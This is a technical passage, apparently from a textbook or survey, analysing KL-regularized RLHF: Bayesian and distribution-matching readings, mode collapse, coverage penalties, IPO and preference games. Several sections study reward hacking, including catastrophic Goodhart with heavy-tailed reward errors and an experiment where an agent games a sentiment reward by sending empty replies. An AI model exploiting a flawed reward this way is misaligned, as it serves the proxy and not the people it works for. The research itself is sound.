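With the KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which "RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" interprets as a posterior with the reference model as its prior and exp(reward/β) as its likelihood. On this reading, the penalty comes from the prior and needs no separate justification as a safeguard.

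This interpretation splits alignment into choosing a target distribution and approximating it. For a chatbot that must never curse, the target could be the reference model with every cursing response removed and the other probabilities rescaled, which involves no exponential. A developer could approximate that target by fine-tuning, or by sampling from the reference model and discarding any response that contains a curse. The split also distinguishes a target that describes the wrong behaviour from a trained model that does not match its target.

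Korbak, Perez and Buckley support their view with what they call a double dissociation. Reward training degenerates without divergence minimization, while divergence minimization works well even without reinforcement learning. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes divergence rather than because it maximizes reward.

### Training towards an explicit target

The second half of the dissociation rests on a family of methods that begin by writing down a target. Let P(y) be the target's weight for each response before normalization, so that the target is p = P/Z. Distributional policy gradients (DPG), which Tetiana Parshakova and co-workers introduced in 2019, minimize the forward KL from p to the model. Samples from the target are hard to obtain, so DPG samples from the model in training and corrects with weights:

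$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The DPG update resembles an ordinary policy-gradient update with P/π as the reward, but DPG does not maximize P/π, as Korbak and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper on distribution matching. The average of P/π over the model's own samples is Z for any model that covers the target, so there is nothing to maximize. They did borrow the use of a baseline from reinforcement learning, subtracting Z from every weight. This reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average, and it makes every sample's update zero once the model matches the target.

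Generative distributional control (GDC), a 2021 method by Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues, uses DPG to control how often a model's text has certain features. A developer might require that every text be about science and that half of the texts mention a woman. GDC's target is the distribution that meets these requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. A requirement on every text excludes the texts that violate it, while a requirement on a percentage weights texts exponentially, $P(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$, where φ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If 10 percent of the original model's texts mention a woman, setting λ to log 9, or about 2.2, raises the share to half.

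With a KL penalty, reward maximization can express a goal such as having a certain percentage of texts mention a woman. A reward of 1 for texts that mention a woman and a β of 1/2.2 give exactly the same optimum as GDC. Korbak and colleagues write that reward maximization cannot express such a goal, because a reward scores one text at a time, but that is true only without the penalty. GDC adds a procedure for calculating the weight from the desired percentage.

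Go, Korbak and colleagues extended DPG to other measures of divergence in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023). An f-divergence is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[f\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)\right],$$

plus a term for any responses that the target excludes. Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the reverse KL, and $f(t) = -\log t$ gives the forward KL. Their algorithm, f-DPG, scores each sampled response by $-f'(\pi/p)$. For the forward KL, this is p/π, the DPG weight. For the reverse KL and a tilted target, it is reward/β minus the log-ratio to the reference, up to a constant, which is the signal that RLHF already uses. RLHF and DPG are therefore two settings of one update rule.

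### The 2022 comparison

Korbak and colleagues tested the methods on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In six tasks, every 40-token text had to have a particular property, such as containing the word "amazing" or expressing positive sentiment. The KL-penalized runs followed Ziegler and colleagues' method, and the GDC runs included the new baseline.

| Required property | Success, KL penalty | Reverse KL from original, KL penalty | Success, GDC | Reverse KL from original, GDC |
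|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "amazing" | 82% | 5.88 | 69% | 4.74 |
| The word "WikiLeaks" | 68% | 6.03 | 77% | 7.53 |
| A word about science | 100% | 5.88 | 54% | 2.11 |
| A word about politics | 100% | 5.92 | 49% | 1.35 |
| Positive sentiment | 98% | 5.98 | 60% | 1.88 |
| Negative sentiment | 95% | 6.00 | 51% | 1.63 |

Models trained on the reward alone succeeded 100 percent of the time on every task, but their reverse KL from the original model ranged from 65 to 117. In the first task, the trained model wrote sentences that kept repeating "amazing". There is good evidence for the first half of the double dissociation.

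The second half of the argument is weaker. GDC stayed closer to the original model on five of the six tasks, and its texts were more varied. But on the same five tasks, the KL-penalized model's texts had the required property more often. The distances from the original model also partly reflect the settings, because the KL-penalized runs adjusted β to keep the KL near a target of 6.0.

A formula in Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, makes the two methods easier to compare. If the original model succeeds with probability $s_0$, the smallest reverse KL at which another model can succeed with probability s is

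$$\kappa(s) = s\log\frac{s}{s_0} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-s_0}.$$

The original model used a science word in about 6 percent of texts. The KL-penalized model raised this to 100 percent with a KL of 5.9 from the original model, although about 2.8 would have been enough. GDC raised it to 54 percent with a KL of 2.1, where the minimum is about 0.9. Both models had more than twice the necessary KL, so GDC was not clearly more efficient on this task.

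These results suggest that the reward and the divergence each explain part of RLHF's success. Reward training alone produced the required property but ruined the text, while GDC preserved its quality and produced the property roughly half to three quarters of the time. GDC also uses the information a reward would provide, since the required property is built into its target. GDC therefore shows that training can work without maximizing expected reward, a narrower conclusion than Korbak, Perez and Buckley drew.

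### Where the likelihood comes from

In ordinary Bayesian inference, a likelihood is the probability of an observation under each hypothesis. Korbak, Perez and Buckley take the evidence in RLHF to be the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. They describe exponentiating the reward as the standard way to represent this assumption, though not the only one. Unlike an ordinary likelihood, exp(reward/β) is not the probability of anything that anyone has observed.

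Conditioning on an actual observation would generally give a posterior different from the tilted distribution. Suppose a person compares a response drawn from the reference model with response C and prefers the drawn response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this preference is 0.047 if the drawn response is A, 0.119 if it is B and 0.5 if it is another copy of C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities and normalizing gives posterior probabilities of 0.38 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.28 for C. The tilted distribution at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.42, because an exponential keeps growing with the reward while the logistic function levels off.

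The temperature β raises a related difficulty, because halving it squares every likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice from independent sources. Someone with a real observation model could not choose to do this, but RLHF developers tune β to get good results. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view offers little help in choosing such settings.

Dymetman also complains that β has no transparent meaning, and proposes choosing a success rate and calculating β from it. For a target of 90 percent correct answers, β should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 percent of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90 percent of the time, β is infinite and no training is needed. This gives β a clear meaning as the multiplier for a constraint, like η in REPS, but not as a property of any evidence.

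One kind of reward does make the formula give exactly the distribution a developer wants. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that is positive for outputs the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. With

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{wanted}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

the tilted distribution equals the wanted one. This works for any target that the reference model covers, so the Bayesian form by itself says almost nothing about how the model should behave. A developer who could write down this reward would already know the target, and fitting a reward model to human comparisons does not in general produce it.

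A defender of the Bayesian view can stop calling the exponential a likelihood and treat it as a chosen rule for turning rewards into a target distribution. Choosing the target is still separate from approximating it, because that separation doesn't depend on where the target comes from.

### When the target itself is concentrated

Korbak, Perez and Buckley credited the KL term with preserving the original model's diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that a KL-regularized model cannot collapse, because the tilted distribution gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can produce. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. A response with a nonzero probability can still be far too unlikely ever to appear.

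They compare two responses under the tilted distribution. Z cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference probabilities are still 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but A is wrong and B and C are both good answers.

| Rewards of A, B and C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.462 | 0.448 | 0.090 |
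| 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 | <0.001 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.01 | <0.001 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 1 | 0.458 | 0.444 | 0.098 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.1 | <0.001 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.01 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 |

When the two right answers, B and C, earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them, so B stays five times as likely as C at every β. Lowering β pushes the wrong answer's probability toward zero but would leave this ratio unchanged even if the reference model favoured B by a factor of a million.

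When two responses have slightly different rewards, a small β makes the optimal policy choose the higher-reward one almost every time. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the optimal policy makes the better response about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

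B and C have equal probability only if their reward difference equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. In the example, 0.1 = β log 5, so β must be about 0.062. With thousands of acceptable responses, a single β is unlikely to give them all equal probability.

Changing the direction of the KL divergence can mean either of two things, and neither guarantees diversity. A developer can keep the tilted distribution as the target and approach it by forward KL, as DPG does. A sufficiently flexible model then ends up at the same concentrated optimum. Alternatively, the developer can replace the penalty with a forward KL from the reference model, which changes the optimum to

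$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. With equal rewards, B is again five times as likely as C. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1 and β = 0.01, C has a probability of 0.97. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that following this objective's gradient is not the same as minimizing a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition that forward KL spreads probability widely need not apply.

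Their simplest experiment asked a three-billion-parameter model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to produce. This demonstrates collapse in practice, but the target cannot fully explain it, because with equal rewards the exact optimum would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that ended up producing only 2s went against the original model's preference, which suggests that chance early in training also mattered.

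GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely. It picks an anchor, z, which is the good response that the reference model considers most likely, and gives every other good response the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right].$$

With B as the anchor and β = 0.01, C's reward becomes 1.016 and the two responses each get a probability of almost exactly one half. In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1s and 2s about equally often. On creative questions, the version with a forward-KL penalty scored 1.60 under a reward model not used in training and gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 1.32 and 4.0 for GRPO. Both scored the same on a measure of diversity in meaning. In one drug-design task, MARA raised the number of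 unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 without making their overall structures more varied.

Equal probability is a natural goal when the outputs are two numbers, but it is a doubtful one for free text, because a correct answer has very many awkward rewordings and the reference model rightly gives most of them low probability.

### Target, divergence or network

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) defend the target distribution. For problems with checkable answers, they consider the ideal model to be the reference model with all wrong answers filtered out, which is the limit of the tilted distribution as β approaches zero. They blame the loss of diversity on using reverse KL to approximate that distribution with a limited network.

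Much of the disagreement is about what counts as diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward response to have a high probability, so they would consider a target lopsided if it gives response B a probability of 0.833 and response C 0.167. Kruszewski and colleagues want training to preserve the solutions that the reference model already had, in the same proportions, so the same target is perfect by their standard.

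They tested their approach on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. They trained it with α-divergences, which range from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The model trained with GRPO did far better than the original model when each had one attempt per problem, but the original model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. Training with α = 0.25 gave the best chance of finding at least one proof in 256 attempts, and values close to 1 matched reinforcement learning on the first attempt.

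The experiment shows that the choice of divergence can trade accuracy for variety, but it does not establish that reverse KL causes collapse. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL term, so any mixture of correct proofs was optimal and the objective did not favour the filtered target. A GRPO run with a KL term (β = 0.1) kept much more of the original model's coverage and, like the α = 0.25 run, made only three problems unsolvable.

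Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean study, isolated the effect of a limited model in a toy problem that could be calculated exactly. A sequence of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, was correct if its first and last digits matched, and the reference model produced a correct sequence about 35 percent of the time. The trained model generated each digit from only the previous one, so it could not match the last digit to the first by comparing them. At β = 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The filtered target gives the other six correct sequences a combined 49 percent.

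When trained by forward KL, the same limited model avoided the collapse but was correct at most 39 percent of the time, barely better than the reference. A more flexible model, which could represent the target exactly, still collapsed at small β when training started from the reference. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. A model can therefore lose diversity because of its target, its limited capacity or the path training takes, and a narrow set of outputs is not enough to identify the cause.

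The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends reverse KL, arguing that it can shift the part of a distribution concerned with a new task while leaving older knowledge alone, whereas forward KL spreads probability to cover the new target and takes it away from what the model already knew. This argument concerns abilities outside the training task, while the Lean results concern the variety of answers within it, so both could be right.

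*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective, which a KL term only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome. If each update treats the divided reward as a fixed number, the method is the DPG update with P equal to the reward, and the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. For example, three outcomes with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 would have probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

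Like MARA, this remedy replaces the target. The critics of the KL term therefore accept part of Korbak, Perez and Buckley's position. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that KL-regularized reinforcement learning is inherently distribution matching and that developers should design the target deliberately. They reject Korbak, Perez and Buckley's other claim, that a KL penalty is enough to keep a model diverse.

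### Where the two interpretations differ

Both interpretations give the KL-regularized objective the same optimum, so many measurements cannot tell them apart. Korbak, Perez and Buckley list one result that their view had yet to explain: in a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and co-workers, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the original model. The tilted distribution accounts for this near the reference. If V is the variance of the reward under the reference model, a weak tilt raises the average reward by about V/β at a KL of about V/(2β²), so

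$$\text{gain in reward} \approx \sqrt{2V\cdot\mathrm{KL}}.$$

But this follows from the objective, whichever name one gives it.

The interpretations differ over repeated training on the same reward, with each result serving as the next reference. In reinforcement learning, this is further progress towards the best policy, whereas on the Bayesian view it counts the same evidence twice and makes the second posterior overconfident. The Bayesian view allows training on two rewards that represent independent evidence, and exact updates should give the same result in either order.

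The two interpretations also differ in how much a failure to match the target matters. In the earlier case where B and C are both correct, with β = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a model that always answers B falls only 0.0018 short of the best possible objective. In reinforcement learning, the problem would count as solved. But the model's reverse KL from the posterior is 0.18, and Dymetman shows that this gap does not vanish as β approaches zero, although the difference in the objective does. A model that always answers C has a gap of 1.79 and loses only 0.018. Under the Bayesian interpretation, a well-trained model should therefore keep the reference model's proportions among correct answers, which a developer can check by sampling. GX-Chen and colleagues' runs that settled on the number 2 failed this test despite earning nearly full reward.

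## Theorems and counterexamples about the inherited assumptions

The optimum of the KL-regularized objective is only as good as the reward and data behind it, whether one reads the objective as reinforcement learning or as Bayesian inference. Control theorists wrote their own cost functions, whereas RLHF learns its reward from comparisons and assumes that a single score explains them. Theorists have since worked out what happens when these assumptions fail and when a model no longer controls everything that follows its actions.

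### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the learned reward U is the true quality plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference, can fail to limit the damage from this error when U has a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that, under the reference model, the probability that U exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the average of U under the reference model is finite, then for any target reward and any positive KL bound, some policy has an average reward above the target and a reverse KL from the reference below the bound.

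The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above it from $p_t$ to c/t, scaling all the responses above the threshold by the same factor. Each of them earns more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p_t}.$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log p_t$ grows more slowly than any positive multiple of $t$, so the KL shrinks to zero as the threshold $t$ rises, while the gain stays at $c$ or more.

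Suppose that, under the reference policy, the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $p_t = 1/t^3$ for $t$ above 1. A policy that raises the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL of 0.15. Raising the probability of exceeding one million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL of only 0.0003. If $p_t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the average reward by 10 would require a KL of at least 7.6.

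Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true quality has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can hardly change its average, so nearly all of the gain is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it.

When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the tilted distribution does not exist. The partition function Z, which is the average of exp(reward/β), is infinite at every β, so the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. A real language model can produce only finitely many responses up to a length limit, which makes Z finite. The theorem is therefore an approximation for rewards that look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

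Errors are much less harmful if they have light tails and are independent of quality. The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so when the errors are independent, the tilt changes the distribution of V exactly as if V were the reward, and quality rises as β falls. Kwa and colleagues state a theorem of this kind. Their printed proof seems to assume its conclusion, but the factorization proves the result whenever Z is finite at every β.

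Independence matters as much as the tails. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then nearly always belong to middling responses with large errors. As one selects for higher and higher scores, average quality tends to 1 and goes no further. (A footnote in the paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling responses, selection favours those closest to 1.)

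Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that this reward model overrated. A policy that used the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is evidence against the catastrophic case for that model, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

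Also, the theorem shows only that the penalty would not rule out the harmful policy, not that training will find it. A bounded reward does rule out that policy, but bounding can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped gets the same reward for every loss beyond the limit, so it has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### Imitating people is not the same as knowing their limits

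*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to a model of careful people may not rule out actions those people would never take, because the model can differ from the people. Ruling out such actions is the appeal of a trustworthy reference model, since a reward may be wrong in ways that nobody can list in advance.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from a reference model that imitates people well and still have a large one from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take some harmful action, and the reference model gives it a probability of 1 percent but otherwise matches them. KL(people ‖ model) is then about 0.01, so the model is a good imitation by the standard of its training. A policy identical to the model has KL(policy ‖ model) = 0, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action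 that the people never take.

Reward training can amplify an action that the reference policy rarely takes. A policy that always takes an action with reference probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the reference policy. A KL budget of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is therefore enough to make any action certain if its reference probability is above 1 in 22,026.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of all computable models of the people. Each model's prior weight is $2^{-L}$, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. For any such model, a second program can copy it until some new kind of event occurs and then pursue the reward. The second program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount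 of earlier data can change their relative weights. After the event, the imitator must therefore still give the reward-seeking continuation a share of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, and a policy can follow that continuation with a total KL of about Δ log 2.

If Δ were 20 bits, the total would be 13.9 nats however long the policy acted, or an average of 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

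Such an imitator is impossible to compute exactly, so no developer has one. An experiment tested whether something similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The Mixtral base model played the student and also served as the agent's reference model. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies and had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

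With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once a transcript contained several empty replies, the base model gave further ones a higher probability. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than this agent's 89 percent of the time, and better than those of an agent with a 10-nat budget 85 percent of the time.

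Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports the claim that imitators allow for simple, inhuman behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether the best reward-seeking plans are simple.

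One proposal is a more cautious reference policy, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the people being imitated and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the set contains the true model, the reference never overestimates how likely people are to take an action, so a limit on KL divergence from the reference is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this reference for a large model.

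### Responses missing from the data

Even when every recorded comparison is correct, the DPO loss can be the same for the optimal policy and for one that outputs gibberish 99 percent of the time. Suppose the three-response example has a fourth response, D, which is gibberish, has a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ and never appears in the comparisons. If we divide the optimal policy's probabilities for A, B and C by 100 and give the remaining 99 percent to D, the log-ratios of A, B and C all fall by the same amount, so the DPO loss does not change.

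RLHF would penalize the change immediately because it samples from the current model. Most samples would be D, with a log-ratio of about 27.6. The reverse KL would be about 27, and at β = 1 that penalty would far outweigh any reward in the example. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that DPO needs global coverage, meaning data that cover every policy training might return, while RLHF's penalty on fresh samples keeps the model within the range of the reference. The DPO loss does nothing to prevent a move towards D, although in practice a network may not make one, since it starts from the reference and generalizes between responses.

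A KL penalty on fresh samples still does not protect against errors in the learned reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why with a coverage coefficient:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The coefficient is 1 for the reference model, 4.0 for the tilted distribution at β = 1, and 20 for a policy that always produces C. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, it is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

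Let e(y) be the error of the learned reward, and let ε be its root-mean-square size on samples from the reference model, which supplied the training pairs. For any other policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[|e|\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

So C measures how much a policy can magnify the reward model's errors. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can be small even when C is large. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1 percent, KL is only 0.08, but C is about 101, and the average error may be ten times as large as on the reference model's text.

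Huang and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with βC(π). Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus this penalty, and compare it with any other policy $\pi_c$. Using the error bound once for each policy shows that the true reward of $\hat\pi$ falls short of that of $\pi_c$ by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi_c)} + \beta\,C(\pi_c) + \left[\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} - \beta\,C(\hat\pi)\right].$$

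The bracket is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far $\hat\pi$ moves from the reference, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. With a suitable $\beta$, the whole expression is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, the trained policy approaches the performance of any policy that the data cover well. The data no longer have to cover every bad policy. The full proof also accounts for comparisons revealing only differences between rewards.

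Their algorithm, χPO, makes the same change inside DPO. It replaces the log-ratio $\log z$, where z is the policy's probability divided by the reference's, with $z + \log z$. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, which would make it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the new optimum gives C a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.89 under the KL penalty. This is worse if C really is the best response, but it protects the policy if C's high reward came from a few misleading comparisons.

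The paper gives an example with four responses in which this caution helps. An ordinary response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two others, with rewards of 1 and 0, are so rare that a dataset of n comparisons has a fair chance of containing neither. If the learner gets these two the wrong way round, then with n = 100 and β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad one a probability of 0.60 and gets an average reward of 0.20, while χPO gives it 0.03 and gets 0.47. Even with the best β, DPO's average reward is only about 0.42, because a larger β also leaves more probability on the fourth response, which is worthless.

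Huang and colleagues compared χPO and DPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model. In a standard setup, the two methods performed about equally well, with χPO winning 56.5 percent of comparisons with a baseline and DPO winning 55.8 percent. After four passes through the data with a tenth of the usual β, χPO won 51.6 percent and DPO won 0.5 percent.

The guarantee's constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer does not know. The guarantee also requires a network that can represent the optimum, and it still assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Developers reused the KL penalty, which control theory uses to penalize effort, to guard against an unreliable reward, but the chi-squared divergence is better suited to that purpose.

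### Preferences without a single score

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the log odds that people prefer one to the other. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people always prefer y to y′. The reward difference that fits their choices is then infinite. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of y′ over y by $e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}$, which is zero for every positive β, so the policy never produces y′, however large the KL penalty.

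People seldom agree unanimously, but small datasets often make it look as if they do. If 80 percent of people prefer one response to another, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time. With one comparison per pair, which is common in language-model data, the recorded preference is always unanimous. DPO can then keep reducing its loss indefinitely by pushing the two log-ratios further apart. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. DPO lost some useful regularization by removing the separate reward model.

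Their alternative drops the log-odds and maximizes the probability of beating a response from a fixed distribution μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\left[p(y \text{ preferred to } y')\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is still a KL-regularized objective whose reward is a response's win rate against μ. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the tilt can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The method is called identity preference optimization (IPO) because it uses the preference probability unchanged.

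To train on recorded pairs, IPO fits the difference between two log-ratios to a label divided by β, where the label is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each pair counts in both orders, with targets of 1/β and 0 for the same difference, so the best compromise is halfway between them. With $\rho$ again standing for the log-ratio of a response, the loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

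At β = 1, training on a single unopposed label raises the winner's odds against the loser to 1.65 times their value under the reference, then stops. If labels for the pair disagree and the first response wins a fraction p of the time, the target for the log of this factor is (2p − 1)/(2β).

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's uniform target pushes a barely better response as far from its rival as a much better one when each pair has only one label. The target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model with zero IPO loss can still assign the worse response a higher probability. In the three-response example, A starts 14 times as likely as C. After training to zero loss on that pair at β = 1, A is still 8.5 times as likely, and C overtakes it only if β is below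 0.19. Whether that is a fault depends on how much one trusts the reference model.

IPO does not solve the coverage problem either. Its loss also depends only on differences between log-ratios, so it is unchanged for the policy that puts 99 percent of its probability on gibberish. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection, and *The Importance of Online Data* proves that IPO needs global coverage as well.

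IPO's objective remains meaningful when preferences form a cycle. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) cites psychological work since the 1960s for the claim that individual preferences are often intransitive. Psychologists dispute how strong that evidence is, but a group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

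If the data contain each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF returns the reference model. IPO's optimum depends on μ. If μ is the reference model, which usually answers A, then C has the highest win rate, 57.5 percent, because it beats A. If μ is uniform, every response wins half the time and the optimum is again the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence on the sampling distribution. If a developer used a weak penalty and made each new model the next μ, the favored response could cycle from C to B to A and back to C indefinitely, because B beats C and A beats B.

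A game avoids the arbitrary choice of opponent. Two players each choose a policy, people compare their responses, and the solution is the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi_{\text{game}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;p(\pi \text{ preferred to } \pi').$$

In the cycle, this policy answers A, B and C equally often, and no opponent beats it more than half the time. If one response beats every other, the solution is to always give that response, even if its majorities are narrow, so the game alone does not protect minority tastes or variety. As Raheja and Pochhi describe, Rémi Munos and co-workers introduced the approach to language models in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that IPO with fresh samples is equivalent to one of their algorithms.

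Solving the game requires broader data than learning a single score does. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve it in general from data that cover only the solution. They constructed two sets of preferences that are indistinguishable in such data, so some error remains however many comparisons people make. Showing that a policy is unbeatable requires evidence about its challengers, and the reference model may almost never produce the strongest one. The Bradley-Terry assumption is often false, but it greatly reduces how much a developer has to observe, because it gives each response a single score that is the same whatever its opponent.

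### Replies that the model does not choose

All the results so far assume that the model writes the whole response. An agent that calls tools or talks to users writes only part of the transcript. The trained model and the reference interact with the same tools and users, so the probabilities of the tools' and users' replies cancel in the ratio of the transcript's probabilities under the two models. The KL penalty is therefore still easy to compute from the model's own tokens, and the KL-regularized objective still makes sense.

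The closed-form optimum does not survive, because tilting whole transcripts would also change the probabilities of the replies. As with the gamble, the best achievable policy comes from the soft Bellman equations, with an ordinary average over replies. Let $h_t$ be the transcript before the model's turn t, and V its soft value. Adding up the optimal log-ratios over a transcript τ gives

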